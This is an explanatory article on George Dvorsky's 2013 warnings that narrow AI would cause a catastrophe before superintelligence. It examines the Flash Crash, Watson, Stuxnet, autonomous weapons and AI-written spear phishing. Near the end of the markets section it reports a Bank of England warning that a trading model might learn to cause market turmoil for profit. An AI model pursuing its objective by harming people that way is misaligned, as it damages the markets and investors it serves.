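# George Dvorsky on the first AI catastrophe: his warnings about near-term accidents and what followed

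## Dvorsky's 2013 argument that catastrophe would come before superintelligence

George Dvorsky is a Canadian science journalist and futurist who argued in 2013 that artificial intelligence (AI) would cause its first catastrophe before it became more intelligent than people. He began his career in journalism in 2012 at io9, a website about science, culture and the future. The technology site Gizmodo now carries io9's articles, and its author page, *George Dvorsky*, lists him as senior editor for science. He was already known among transhumanists, who want people to use technology to extend their own abilities and lifespans. When io9 introduced him to its readers, he chaired the board of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which he helped found, and ran its programme for the rights of highly intelligent animals. IEET's page *Journalism, Human Enhancement & The Singularity*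 (2013) also names him as co-founder of the Toronto Transhumanist Association. AI was one of his many subjects, along with bioethics, neuroscience and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

Narrow AI, or weak AI, matches or exceeds people at one kind of task, such as chess, but cannot do others, such as driving a car. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could handle the broad range of tasks that people can, and a superintelligence would be far more capable than people at almost all of them. Dvorsky mostly uses "the Singularity" to mean the arrival of AI that keeps improving itself beyond human level. He often calls any strong narrow system an "expert system", though the term strictly means a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists.

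### The steps of the argument

Dvorsky made this argument in *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?*, an io9 article that was online by 1 April 2013, when the user Daveski17 (2013) started a thread about it on the Wilders Security forum. Dvorsky accepts that the Singularity, which he calls an "intelligence explosion" after the mathematician I. J. Good, would permanently end human control. But he writes about the period before it, when a narrow system might do enormous damage while people could still stop it.

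Dvorsky worries more about AI's speed than its power. His main example is high-frequency trading, the automated buying and selling of securities within milliseconds, where programs can make 500 transactions in a second while human traders look on. He also cites the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. He uses trading to illustrate the speed that other critical systems may reach, at which people would learn what had gone wrong only after the harm was done. He does not predict that trading itself will cause the disaster.

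The builders of these systems also cannot fully explain them. Dvorsky's example is Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, whose lead researcher admitted that he did not know why it got particular questions right or wrong. Dvorsky argues that engineers who cannot explain a system's failures cannot anticipate the next one, and that once such systems answer questions beyond human understanding, nobody will reliably notice a wrong answer. The second problem is more serious because it keeps people from detecting errors as well as predicting them.

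Dvorsky also warns that narrow systems lack common sense, calling them both "extremely powerful" and "extremely stupid". He imagines robots that learn by sharing instructions over their own network. If a robot receives instructions that do not fit its task, it carries them out anyway because it cannot recognise that they make no sense. He estimates that serious damage from this sort of mistake is 30 to 40 years away.

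These traits would matter little in a quiz program, but people are giving such systems control of infrastructure that grows more digital and interconnected each year, and that Dvorsky expects to be "brittle as glass" within a few decades. An error in one fast, opaque, literal-minded system can then spread through everything connected to it before anyone understands what is happening.

The first three premises describe machines that existed in 2013. The last, which is mainly about the future, is why Dvorsky did not expect a catastrophe soon. He thought infrastructure was not yet integrated enough for anything really terrible to happen.

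Dvorsky writes that narrow systems will escape human comprehension and control "as a consequence" of exceeding people in their own area, but a system can outperform people and still be understood. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone, and its designers can account for every digit. Expert systems in the strict sense are also fairly easy to explain, because people wrote their rules. Opacity comes from how engineers build a system, for instance by combining many interacting programs as IBM did with Watson, so Dvorsky needed to argue for it separately.

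### What he predicted and what he proposed

The disasters he names cover a lot of ground. Narrow AI could:

- knock out the electric grid
- damage nuclear power plants
- bring about a global economic collapse
- misdirect autonomous vehicles and robots
- take control of a factory or a military installation
- release a "propagating blight", something that copies itself and resists removal, in the digital world or the physical one

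Later in the article he warns of two more dangers, an arms race between hostile programs and a narrow system that carries out a badly stated goal too well. He expects the second in the years just before the Singularity. The system might weight one part of its goal far too heavily and another far too lightly, then make sweeping changes almost instantly. Dvorsky gives no example, but a grid controller told only to minimise cost might cut off the customers who were most expensive to supply, including hospitals. The controller would be working correctly, and better engineering would only make it follow the faulty instruction more effectively.

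In 2013, Dvorsky wrote that the first true AI catastrophe was "still several decades off", and that by the 2040s, "if not sooner", the world would be "susceptible to these sorts of problems". The 2040s were his estimate of when the world would become vulnerable, not a deadline for a catastrophe. "If not sooner" allows for an earlier date, but not one so early that it contradicts "several decades off". A disaster in the 2020s would support his reasoning about how such disasters happen but count against his timing.

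He is less consistent about severity. Early in the article he says a pre-Singularity catastrophe will be containable, "but just barely". By the end he says only that it will "hopefully" be containable and relatively minor. He thinks the catastrophe will probably serve as "a call to action" ahead of worse episodes, but he gives no reason for expecting people to heed it.

Dvorsky's one-sentence remedy is that people need to make sure their systems are "secure, smart, and resilient". Security protects against attacks, and resilience helps whatever the cause of a failure. His use of "smart" is less clear, since the article is about the danger of clever machines; perhaps he means systems with enough common sense to refuse an absurd instruction. He proposes nothing for the problem that engineers cannot explain their own systems. He comes closest to a concrete mechanism when he discusses trading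 and mentions measures to halt a crash once it starts.

### Problems in the reasoning

Dvorsky never defines "catastrophe". His examples range from a worldwide economic collapse to an event that is "relatively minor in scope", and without a threshold nobody can settle whether the first AI catastrophe has happened. He doesn't define "containable" either. If the damage comes faster than people can react, containing it can only mean stopping it from spreading further. A blackout that engineers end after a week would count as contained, however much it harmed people during that week.

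Dvorsky also does not separate accidents from attacks. He writes that power systems could fall to "errors and deliberate attacks", that a takeover could be "deliberate or accidental", and that the robots with the wrong instructions might do damage by mistake or because of a malicious amateur hacker. His examples include both the Morris worm of 1988, which he presents as an experiment that got out of hand, and Stuxnet, a program built to infiltrate the control systems of Iranian nuclear facilities. The distinction matters because an attacker needs only vulnerable infrastructure. Poor common sense in the target system might help, but ordinary software with a security hole is enough. Attacks are therefore evidence that infrastructure is fragile, but they don't help much in judging whether narrow AI will fail badly by itself.

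Other writers have distinguished between these cases. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) compiled a timeline of AI failures that excluded those caused by hacking or other intentional acts. They also counted only failures of the intelligence the system was supposed to have, because on the loosest definition any program with an "if statement" is narrow AI and every software bug is an AI failure. Their list includes the Flash Crash but not the Morris worm or Stuxnet.

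Dvorsky's timing is also unclear. He opens by asking what to expect just after the arrival of the "first true artificial intelligence", and answers that it will be a dangerous era of weak and narrow AI. But his definition of the Singularity includes the development of human-like AGI. If that is what he means by "true" AI, the opening places the danger after the Singularity, while the rest of the article places it before. The two would agree if "true" AI meant the first really powerful narrow system, but that is an odd use of the word. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, the containable disaster and the call to action make sense only if the danger comes before the Singularity, so his argument should be judged on that version.

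### If the system is general

Dvorsky's scheme includes narrow systems and self-improving ones, with very little in between. The language models behind today's chatbots fit neither category, because they do many kinds of work but are not the runaway superintelligence he had in mind. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by a team chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assesses such systems, which it calls "general-purpose AI". Its findings can be used to check which of Dvorsky's premises depend on AI being narrow.

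Dvorsky's concern about opacity still applies, as Bengio's team describes the inner workings of these models as "poorly understood". His concern about speed applies in a changed form. The team is concerned about AI agents, which use software tools themselves to carry out tasks over many steps, because their autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. This difficulty comes more from a lack of human monitoring than from the systems' speed, but it supports his argument in the same way. Organisations are also deploying AI in critical infrastructure, as Dvorsky expected.

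General models have more common sense than Watson had. They know that Toronto, Watson's most famous wrong answer, is not a US city. But their performance is still uneven, or "jagged", as the *International AI Safety Report* calls it. On evidence published before December 2025, leading systems excelled at difficult mathematics but struggled to count objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in long tasks. Newer models keep fixing particular failures of this kind, so this premise is becoming outdated faster than Dvorsky's others.

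Dvorsky's reassurance that people can contain these disasters rests largely on the systems being narrow, since a system that can do only one sort of thing can do only so much harm. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that an AGI would show every kind of failure that narrow systems show, plus new ones that arise when those failures combine. Bengio's team judged in early 2026 that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape everyone's control, though they were improving in the relevant areas. Dvorsky's claim that disaster can come before superintelligence therefore holds up fairly well for general AI, but there is less support for his claim that people will be able to contain it.

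### Earlier and later versions of the idea

Others had expected this before Dvorsky. In October 2008 the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen wrote on their blog that it was "just a matter of time" until a decision by a computer or robot caused a human disaster, probably in circumstances its designers could not have predicted. Wallach and Allen (2008) rated six ways to reduce the risk. They gave keeping machines out of situations with unpredictable consequences an "extremely low" chance of success, because engineers were already building systems whose actions they could not always predict. They judged it "too late" to keep dangerous weapons away from computers. A year later, Wallach wrote in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that the computers most likely to harm a number of people were those that control power grids, financial networks or lethal weapons, which is close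 to Dvorsky's list. Neither piece depends on a Singularity, and Wallach and Allen doubted that anyone could know whether human-level machines were possible. Dvorsky added an emphasis on speed, a rough date, and the claim that the disaster would come just before something worse.

Five years after Dvorsky's article, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) treated the subject more systematically in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. They sorted several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI is and whose agency causes the harm. They distinguish narrow AI, "young" AI (slightly above human level and starting to improve itself), and "mature" AI (which has taken over the world). Across these levels, they separate human error, human terror, risks that people knowingly take for profit, and harms that arise from competition. Dvorsky's central scenario appears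 in their table as "accident in critical infrastructure", under narrow AI and human error, separate from the attacks he grouped with it.

Unlike Dvorsky, Turchin and Denkenberger define "catastrophe". They use it to mean human extinction or the end of civilisation, which rules out nearly everything on Dvorsky's list, and certainly anything "relatively minor". Narrow AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in that sense. They think a virus that uses some narrow AI to write convincing phishing emails and adapt itself to many kinds of hardware would not cause extinction if it struck a single domain. It would have to reach almost all computerised systems, or arrive together with many other viruses, and someone would probably have to design it for maximum damage. Most of what they write about infrastructure concerns such viruses. They include the accident itself in their table but analyse it little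 further.

Turchin and Denkenberger support Dvorsky's point about brittleness. One reader on the Daveski17 thread had responded to a worry about a menacing cash machine by suggesting unplugging it. Turchin and Denkenberger explain that this answer gets weaker as power generation, transport and food production come to depend entirely on computers, because switching the computers off then leaves people without food, heating and medication.

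They leave the relative probability of the scenarios to future work, so the classification shows only that a narrow-AI stage of global risk is conceivable. They also expect the danger to peak later than Dvorsky's opening suggests, between the first self-improving AI and the moment when AI gains global power. Still, they say that the two main camps in the debate, people worried about jobs and people worried about a machine takeover, both neglect risks such as narrow-AI viruses. Methods for aligning a superintelligence with human values would probably not help against these viruses, since narrow systems depend mainly on the people who build and use them.

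## The accidents he reasoned from, and what later research found

Dvorsky's 2013 article relies on four past events: the Morris worm of 1988, the Stuxnet attack on Iran, a wrong answer that IBM's Watson gave on television in 2011, and the Flash Crash of 2010. Only the Flash Crash comes close to the kind of accident he predicted, and later research found that the machines played a different role in it from the one he described.

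### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. In his io9 article Dvorsky describes the worm as an attempt to measure the size of the network, and concludes that accidents will happen despite people's best intentions. But according to the Second Circuit's ruling on Morris's appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor network security was by exploiting flaws he had found. He made the worm hard to detect and released it from a computer at MIT to hide its origin.

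The accident happened because Morris badly underestimated how often his worm would check the same computer. The worm checked whether each computer it reached already had a copy. Morris worried that programmers would block it by setting their machines to answer "yes" falsely, so he had it copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". A computer checked 70 times would end up with about ten extra copies. Machines slowed down and crashed. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

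Dvorsky puts the total damage at $10,000 to $100,000, which is far too low. The court put the cost at $200 to more than $53,000 per site, so two sites at the top of that range would exceed his maximum. The worm disabled an estimated 6,000 computers, and a commonly quoted range for the total damage is $100,000 to $10 million. Dvorsky is nearly right about the fine, which was $10,050, but he leaves out the three years of probation and 400 hours of community service.

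The Morris worm supports Dvorsky's point about interconnection, since the fault blocked the route people would have used to send the fix. It is weak evidence about AI because the program followed a few fixed rules. It was also only partly an accident, since Morris broke into the computers on purpose and crashed them by mistake. The judges upheld his conviction because the law required only that he intended the break-in.

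### Stuxnet and Watson

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges, as its makers intended. Dvorsky presents it as a forerunner of cyberweapons that could take control of a rival's systems, and warns that self-copying code may have effects nobody foresaw. Stuxnet did spread to computers outside Iran, but it did little harm there because its destructive instructions ran only on the specific equipment it was built to attack. It is good evidence that industrial control systems are vulnerable, but rather weak evidence that self-copying code causes harm its makers didn't intend.

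Watson's mistake was at least a failure of AI. In February 2011 it got a "U.S. Cities" clue about a city whose largest airport is named for a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named for a battle in that war. The answer was Chicago, but Watson said Toronto. Dvorsky calls this "not a terrible guess" because Toronto's Billy Bishop Airport bears a war hero's name. The guess was worse than he thought, because Bishop was a First World War flying ace and his airport is the smaller of the city's two main ones.

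David Ferrucci, the lead researcher whose puzzlement Dvorsky quotes, did explain this answer. Watson had learned in training that Jeopardy's category titles often only loosely describe the answer, so it gave "U.S. Cities" little weight, and the clue itself never mentioned a US city. There are also American towns called Toronto, and the Canadian one has a team in baseball's American League. IBM's engineers could not have predicted the error, but they could work out afterwards roughly how it happened.

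Watson also had very low confidence in the answer, about 14%, with Chicago just behind at 11%. The display showed five question marks after "Toronto". Watson had bet only $947 of its more than $36,000, but players place their final bets before they see the clue, so the small bet didn't reflect its confidence in the answer. In the earlier rounds, Watson didn't buzz in when its confidence was too low, but the final round requires everyone to answer.

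Watson's 14% confidence in its answer weakens Dvorsky's worry about unnoticed errors, because a low score warns operators, who could set the system to refer doubtful decisions to a person. That works only if the confidence estimates are accurate and the system is allowed not to answer. The second condition may not hold for a power grid, where doing nothing is also a decision. Watson is therefore better evidence for Dvorsky's claim that narrow systems lack common sense than for his claim that their errors will go unnoticed.

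### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Dvorsky dates the crash to 5 May, but it happened on 6 May. Bad news about European debt had already made investors nervous that day. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash, Two Years On* (Biesenbach and Cipriani, 2012) explains that a seller would normally spread an order of that size over several hours. This company used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

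High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They profit by trading constantly and try to hold little at any moment, so they soon began selling too. As other buyers withdrew, the fast traders increasingly traded with one another, and these trades all counted as volume. If 5,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 450. If fast traders then pass contracts around until the volume reaches 40,000, it sells 3,600, even though nobody new wants to buy. In the actual crash, volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

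In about 13 minutes, the program sold some 35,000 contracts and the price fell 5.1%. By then, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of what they had been that morning. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange reopened with an auction. Prices steadied at once, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

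Individual shares fared worse because many firms that normally stand ready to buy them had stepped back to check whether their data were correct. The only bids left for some sell orders were "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers posted to meet a formal duty to quote something. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those of a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

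### Who or what caused it

The staffs of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published this account in September 2010 and identified the large sell order as the trigger. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) also concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. The regulators based part of their account on an early version of the paper, so the two findings are not independent. The evidence is still unusually good, because the economists had records showing which trading account made each E-mini trade.

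Those records show that the fast traders had little capacity to absorb the sale. They and the slower market makers together never held more than a net 6,000 contracts, while the fund company wanted to sell 75,000. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders also sold off about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier.

In a paper the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2016, Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three days before it. The slower market makers changed how they traded as prices fell, but the fast traders did not. On the three earlier days, fast traders accounted for about 34% of the buying from sellers already in the market. Their share was 58% for the last 100 contracts before the price rose, then dropped to 15% for the first 100 at the higher price. The economists argue that in a calm market this pattern speeds up price changes only slightly, but on 6 May it used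 up buy orders that were already running out.

The fast traders' programs were doing what they did every day, and the fund company's program did exactly what its users had told it to do. This is a problem for Dvorsky's account, in which the catastrophe comes from an algorithm "run amok". The fund company's program is a better example of another of his dangers, the badly stated goal. He doesn't make the connection, because he writes about the fast traders and never mentions the sell order. It would also have been a weak example of an AI accident, since a rule to sell 9% of volume is barely AI, even on a generous definition.

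Other economists studied why the market was so fragile that day. Dvorsky quotes an "independent study" that blamed "the new dynamics at play in the current market structure". The study is *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* (Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara, 2011), though he appears to have mixed in a finding about aggressive trading from Kirilenko's team. Easley and his co-authors argue that order flow had become "toxic", meaning that the firms offering to buy and sell were losing money to better-informed traders and so had reason to leave. They estimate toxicity from the imbalance between buying and selling, and calculate that it reached a record at 2:30, two minutes before the big sell order began.

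Biesenbach and Cipriani also describe work by the economist Ananth Madhavan, who measured how trading had split across many exchanges by squaring each exchange's share of trading and adding up the results. The total is 1 if all trading happens on one exchange, and 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, if four exchanges split it equally. Stocks whose trading was more scattered in the previous month were affected more by the crash, perhaps because each exchange had fewer buyers to absorb a sudden sale. The sell order could still have been the trigger. Madhavan's finding helps explain why one order was enough, and supports Dvorsky's view that connected systems become brittle.

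The crash was also slower than his emphasis on milliseconds suggests. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014) found that detailed order data could signal a likely flash crash about a minute in advance, which is plenty of time for an automatic safeguard to act, though not for a committee of regulators.

### The Sarao case

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his bedroom in his parents' house in London. He had been "spoofing", or misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders he intended to cancel. In the *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, he admitted doing this on the day of the crash. For more than two hours, his program kept large sell orders just far enough from the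 market price that almost nobody would accept them. These made up 20–29% of the sell orders on display, and the program replaced or changed them more than 19,000 times.

According to the order, Sarao "contributed to" an extreme imbalance in the market, which is a weaker claim than that he caused the crash. He switched the program off at 2:40 p.m. New York time, while the price was still falling, but kept placing other false orders by hand until about 2:45. A study of that day's trading, co-written by the former SEC commissioner Joseph Grundfest, found it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders were the cause, according to Fortune (2016). Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

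The case means the Flash Crash was not purely an accident, although nobody has shown that Sarao wanted a crash. It also gives Dvorsky a better example of machine gullibility than Watson does, because many trading programs base their decisions on the balance of orders, and a person with a fairly simple tool could mislead them for hours.

### Crashes too fast for people

Dvorsky wrote about trading again in September 2013, in the io9 article *A new digital ecology is evolving, and humans are being left behind*. He described a study in which a team led by Neil Johnson, a physicist at the University of Miami, counted 18,520 "ultrafast extreme events" in share prices between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day.

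To count as one of Johnson's events, a share's price had to move in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. A $50 share would have to rise or fall by more than 40 cents. The E-mini's fall on 6 May lasted more than 500 times as long as the limit, so Johnson's events are a different phenomenon. They are a better match for Dvorsky's worry about speed, because a person needs about a second just to notice a danger and react.

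Johnson found that these events became much more common as their duration dropped below human reaction time. He told Dvorsky that only programs trade at this speed, and that many of them use similar simple strategies, so many can suddenly buy or sell together. He also thought the rise in such events before the 2008 financial crisis "strongly suggests" a link between the two. He read too much into a correlation, because prices were swinging more widely in those years anyway, which would produce more moves above 0.8% whatever the cause.

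Dvorsky goes beyond Johnson's data. Johnson worried that all-machine contests might spread to cyberwarfare, and Dvorsky adds that this could bring down energy or computer infrastructure, or even produce an advanced AI. Johnson was more optimistic. He pointed out that trading algorithms are deterministic and often simple, which should make their collective behaviour easier to model than that of people.

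Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon offered a more ordinary explanation for many of these events. They studied "mini flash crashes" in the most volatile months of the same period and blamed market rules and the splitting of trade across exchanges. American rules protected only the best price on each exchange. A trader could use an "intermarket sweep order" to take those best prices everywhere at once and then keep trading at worse and worse prices. If an exchange has only a few hundred shares on offer at each price, a single large sweep order can push the price through ten levels within milliseconds. That would meet Johnson's definition without any contest between algorithms, and the trader behind the order might be a slow-moving pension fund. On this view, regulators could prevent many of the crashes by changing a rule.

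### Markets since 2010

Dvorsky feared "massive and irrecoverable losses" if trading grew faster and nobody put adequate measures in place to halt a crash. By 2012, Biesenbach and Cipriani write, regulators had introduced circuit breakers, which pause trading in an individual share after a sharp move, and banned stub quotes. They also required brokers to control the risks from customers who trade directly on the market.

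Johnson doubted that slowing trade would help. He compared a minimum transaction time to holding shoppers at the door before a sale and then letting them stampede. The five-second pause in 2010 suggests that a brief halt can help, at least when an exchange reopens in an orderly way. Kirilenko and his colleagues therefore recommend short pauses followed by auctions.

Trading pauses can themselves cause trouble when they stop one market but not connected markets. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times. Dealers could not value funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading, and some of those funds fell far below the value of their holdings. On 7 October 2016, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar within minutes, then recovered most of it. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found no single cause but thought that a pause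 in Chicago's currency futures had led some dealers elsewhere to withdraw.

The European crash of 2 May 2022 began with a typing error. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it. As in 2010, an algorithm then carried out a bad instruction as given, selling $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest.

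Modern AI has not yet caused a comparable crash, but central banks are considering how it might. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models could all react to stress in the same way. It also said a trading model might learn that market turmoil is profitable and act to cause it, a risk very close to the badly stated goal Dvorsky described.

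None of these crashes caused irrecoverable losses on the scale he had in mind. The $1 trillion that "vanished" in 2010 was a fall in the market value of shares, and people who kept their shares recovered nearly all of it. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their earlier prices. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, but the cut-off was 60% from the earlier price, so someone who sold a $40 share for $20 did not get it back.

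Investors' confidence took longer to recover. They withdrew nearly $57 billion from American share funds between the crash and the end of August, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*, though the European debt crisis also gave them reasons to sell.

Dvorsky left out the clearest case of a permanent loss. On 1 August 2012, eight months before his article, the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes because a technician had failed to install new code on one of its servers. The firm needed a rescue from outside investors to survive. The software was ordinary, and the damage stayed mostly within the company.

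## His warnings about weapons, hacking and vehicle fleets, 2012 to 2019

Dvorsky had warned about dangerous machines before his 2013 article, and he returned to the subject several times afterwards. These other pieces are mostly about how people might deliberately use AI, for example to kill soldiers, hijack cars or trick strangers into clicking on a malicious link. They also rely heavily on interviews, so many of the arguments are not his own.

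### The case against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Dvorsky wrote about such weapons in 2012 in *The Case Against Autonomous Killing Machines*, an io9 article on Gizmodo that draws on an interview with Wendell Wallach, the ethicist who in 2008 had predicted a disaster caused by a computer. Some weapons were already partly autonomous. Dvorsky's examples include Patriot missiles, the Aegis system on warships, and a sentry robot that Samsung Techwin built for the border between the two Koreas. The robot could detect intruders and fire a machine gun at them, but only with a person's permission. Dvorsky points out that "a simple change to engagement policy" could remove that requirement.

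The US Air Force was also changing how it described the human role, from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A person in the loop must approve an attack before the weapon fires, whereas a person on the loop can only veto it, so the weapon can attack while the operator is looking away. Wallach said that at the speed of modern combat it was "dubious to think that a human can always react in time". Dvorsky made much the same argument about trading programs the following year.

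Dvorsky was uneasy even about weapons systems that keep a person "in the loop", where a human decides whether to fire. REDOWL, an attachment for US military robots, could locate a sniper and mark the spot with a red laser, leaving soldiers to decide whether to shoot. He asked whether the soldier was then in the machine's loop, rather than the other way round. A soldier under fire has little chance to check what the laser is pointing at.

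Wallach told Dvorsky that some military thinkers feared these weapons would make wars easier to start, because they seem to offer a quick victory with few losses. Wallach also expected weaker countries and groups to build their own. The article's warnings about "devastating friendly fire" and an arms race come from Dvorsky's summary of the critics, not from his quotes from Wallach.

Dvorsky treats friendly fire as a future risk, but the Patriot missile system, one of his own examples, had already caused it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In the Tornado's case, the system misclassified the aircraft as a missile, and the crew, who had little time to decide, accepted the classification. The Tornado case supports Wallach's doubts about human review better than anything in the article.

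Wallach wanted the US president to ban autonomous killing machines by executive order. He had given up on arms control because more than three decades of talks on weapons such as cruise missiles had failed. He hoped instead that an order would bring the rest of NATO along and, in its "strong form", become part of international humanitarian law. He accepted that some countries would cheat, but thought a moral rule could be worth having anyway. However, a later president can revoke an executive order, and the strong form needs the kind of international agreement Wallach considered almost impossible.

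No president has signed such an order. In November 2012 the Pentagon issued a directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but lets the military develop autonomous weapons after a senior review.

### Libya and the battlefield since

The best-known case of a possible attack by an autonomous weapon comes from Libya's civil war. In March 2020 the government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, began an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces. A year later the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that carries explosives and crashes into its target. The panel said these weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

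Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) was typical of the coverage that followed. But the panel's "or" leaves open that ordinary, remotely piloted drones carried out the attacks, and the panel attributes no particular death to a Kargu-2. The International Committee of the Red Cross's case study *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that the drone also has a manual mode. According to bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’*, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, whose article drew attention to the panel's report, noted that the report did not establish which mode the operators had used.

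The panel was poorly placed to find out because the fighting and the pandemic led it to gather most of its evidence remotely, through testimony and social media. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* argues that, without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, the panel could hardly have known they were flying autonomously.

The manufacturer, STM, denied it. According to The EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive said an operator has to press a button before the drone attacks. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official İsmail Demir also insisted that a person always gives the final order. Neither is neutral, since the panel had found that Turkey broke the arms embargo by supplying these drones. Still, nobody has published evidence that settles the matter. Some later accounts are much firmer than the panel was. *The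 AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, describes the case as autonomous drones tracking and attacking retreating forces, and misdates it to 2021.

It's also hard to tell how common such attacks are now. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) says that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used autonomous modes in combat. In Ukraine, both sides have drones that can keep following a target after jamming cuts the radio link, but a person has usually chosen the target. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' claims that drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale.

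These are all cases of people using weapons as they meant to. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned for a ban, writes in Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that the trouble in Libya was the deliberate targeting of retreating soldiers, not a mistake about who they were. He thinks campaigners were wrong to concentrate on accidents, because weapons that work perfectly are more dangerous. A lethal quadcopter could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish, and a shipping container might hold a million of them. None would need a human operator, so one person could launch them all at once.

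Other critics still worry about accidents. Dawes (2021), in *UN fails to agree on 'killer robot' ban*, borrows weapons expert Paul Scharre's image of a "runaway gun" that keeps firing after the soldier releases the trigger. Unlike a soldier's single misjudgment, a fault in a targeting program could cause the same mistake in every weapon that runs it. Dvorsky described a very similar disaster in 2013. The best-documented accidents, though, involve older weapons under human supervision, like the Patriot. No case of a fully autonomous weapon attacking the wrong people by mistake is as well documented, but that is only mildly reassuring because militaries say so little about how they use such weapons.

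### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They failed to agree on a ban at their review conference in December 2021.

Before the next one, in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. The treaty's 128 members agreed only to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some governments had objected to the word "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the work should clarify which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows but states could regulate.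 The members have not decided whether the result will be legally binding. Most countries wanted it to be, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Wallach's pessimism about arms control has therefore held up so far. He was also right that the public would dislike these weapons. Russell cites a poll in which 61% of adults across 28 countries opposed them. Governments have kept developing them despite this opposition.

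### Hacking with AI

In 2017 Dvorsky wrote about cybercrime in Gizmodo's *Hackers Have Already Started to Weaponize Artificial Intelligence*. His main evidence was an experiment that two data scientists at the security firm ZeroFOX had run the year before. They built an AI called SNAP_R that studied Twitter users' posts and then wrote each user a tweet designed to get them to click on a link. This is "spear phishing", a fraud tailored to the victim. The test used harmless links. For comparison, the Forbes journalist Thomas Fox-Brewster did the same job by hand.

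| | SNAP_R | Fox-Brewster |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets per minute | 6.75 | 1.075 |
| People targeted | over 800 | 129 |
| People who clicked | 275 | 49 |
| Success rate | about 34% | 38% |

Dvorsky reports the first three rows and says that the AI also had a "substantially better conversion rate", but his own figures contradict this. The last row, calculated from them, shows that Fox-Brewster persuaded a slightly larger share of his targets. The AI caught more than five times as many people because it sent over six times as many tweets in the same two hours or so. With only one human competitor, the test can't show much about how persuasive people are in general, but it is good evidence that automation makes personalised fraud easy to carry out on a large scale.

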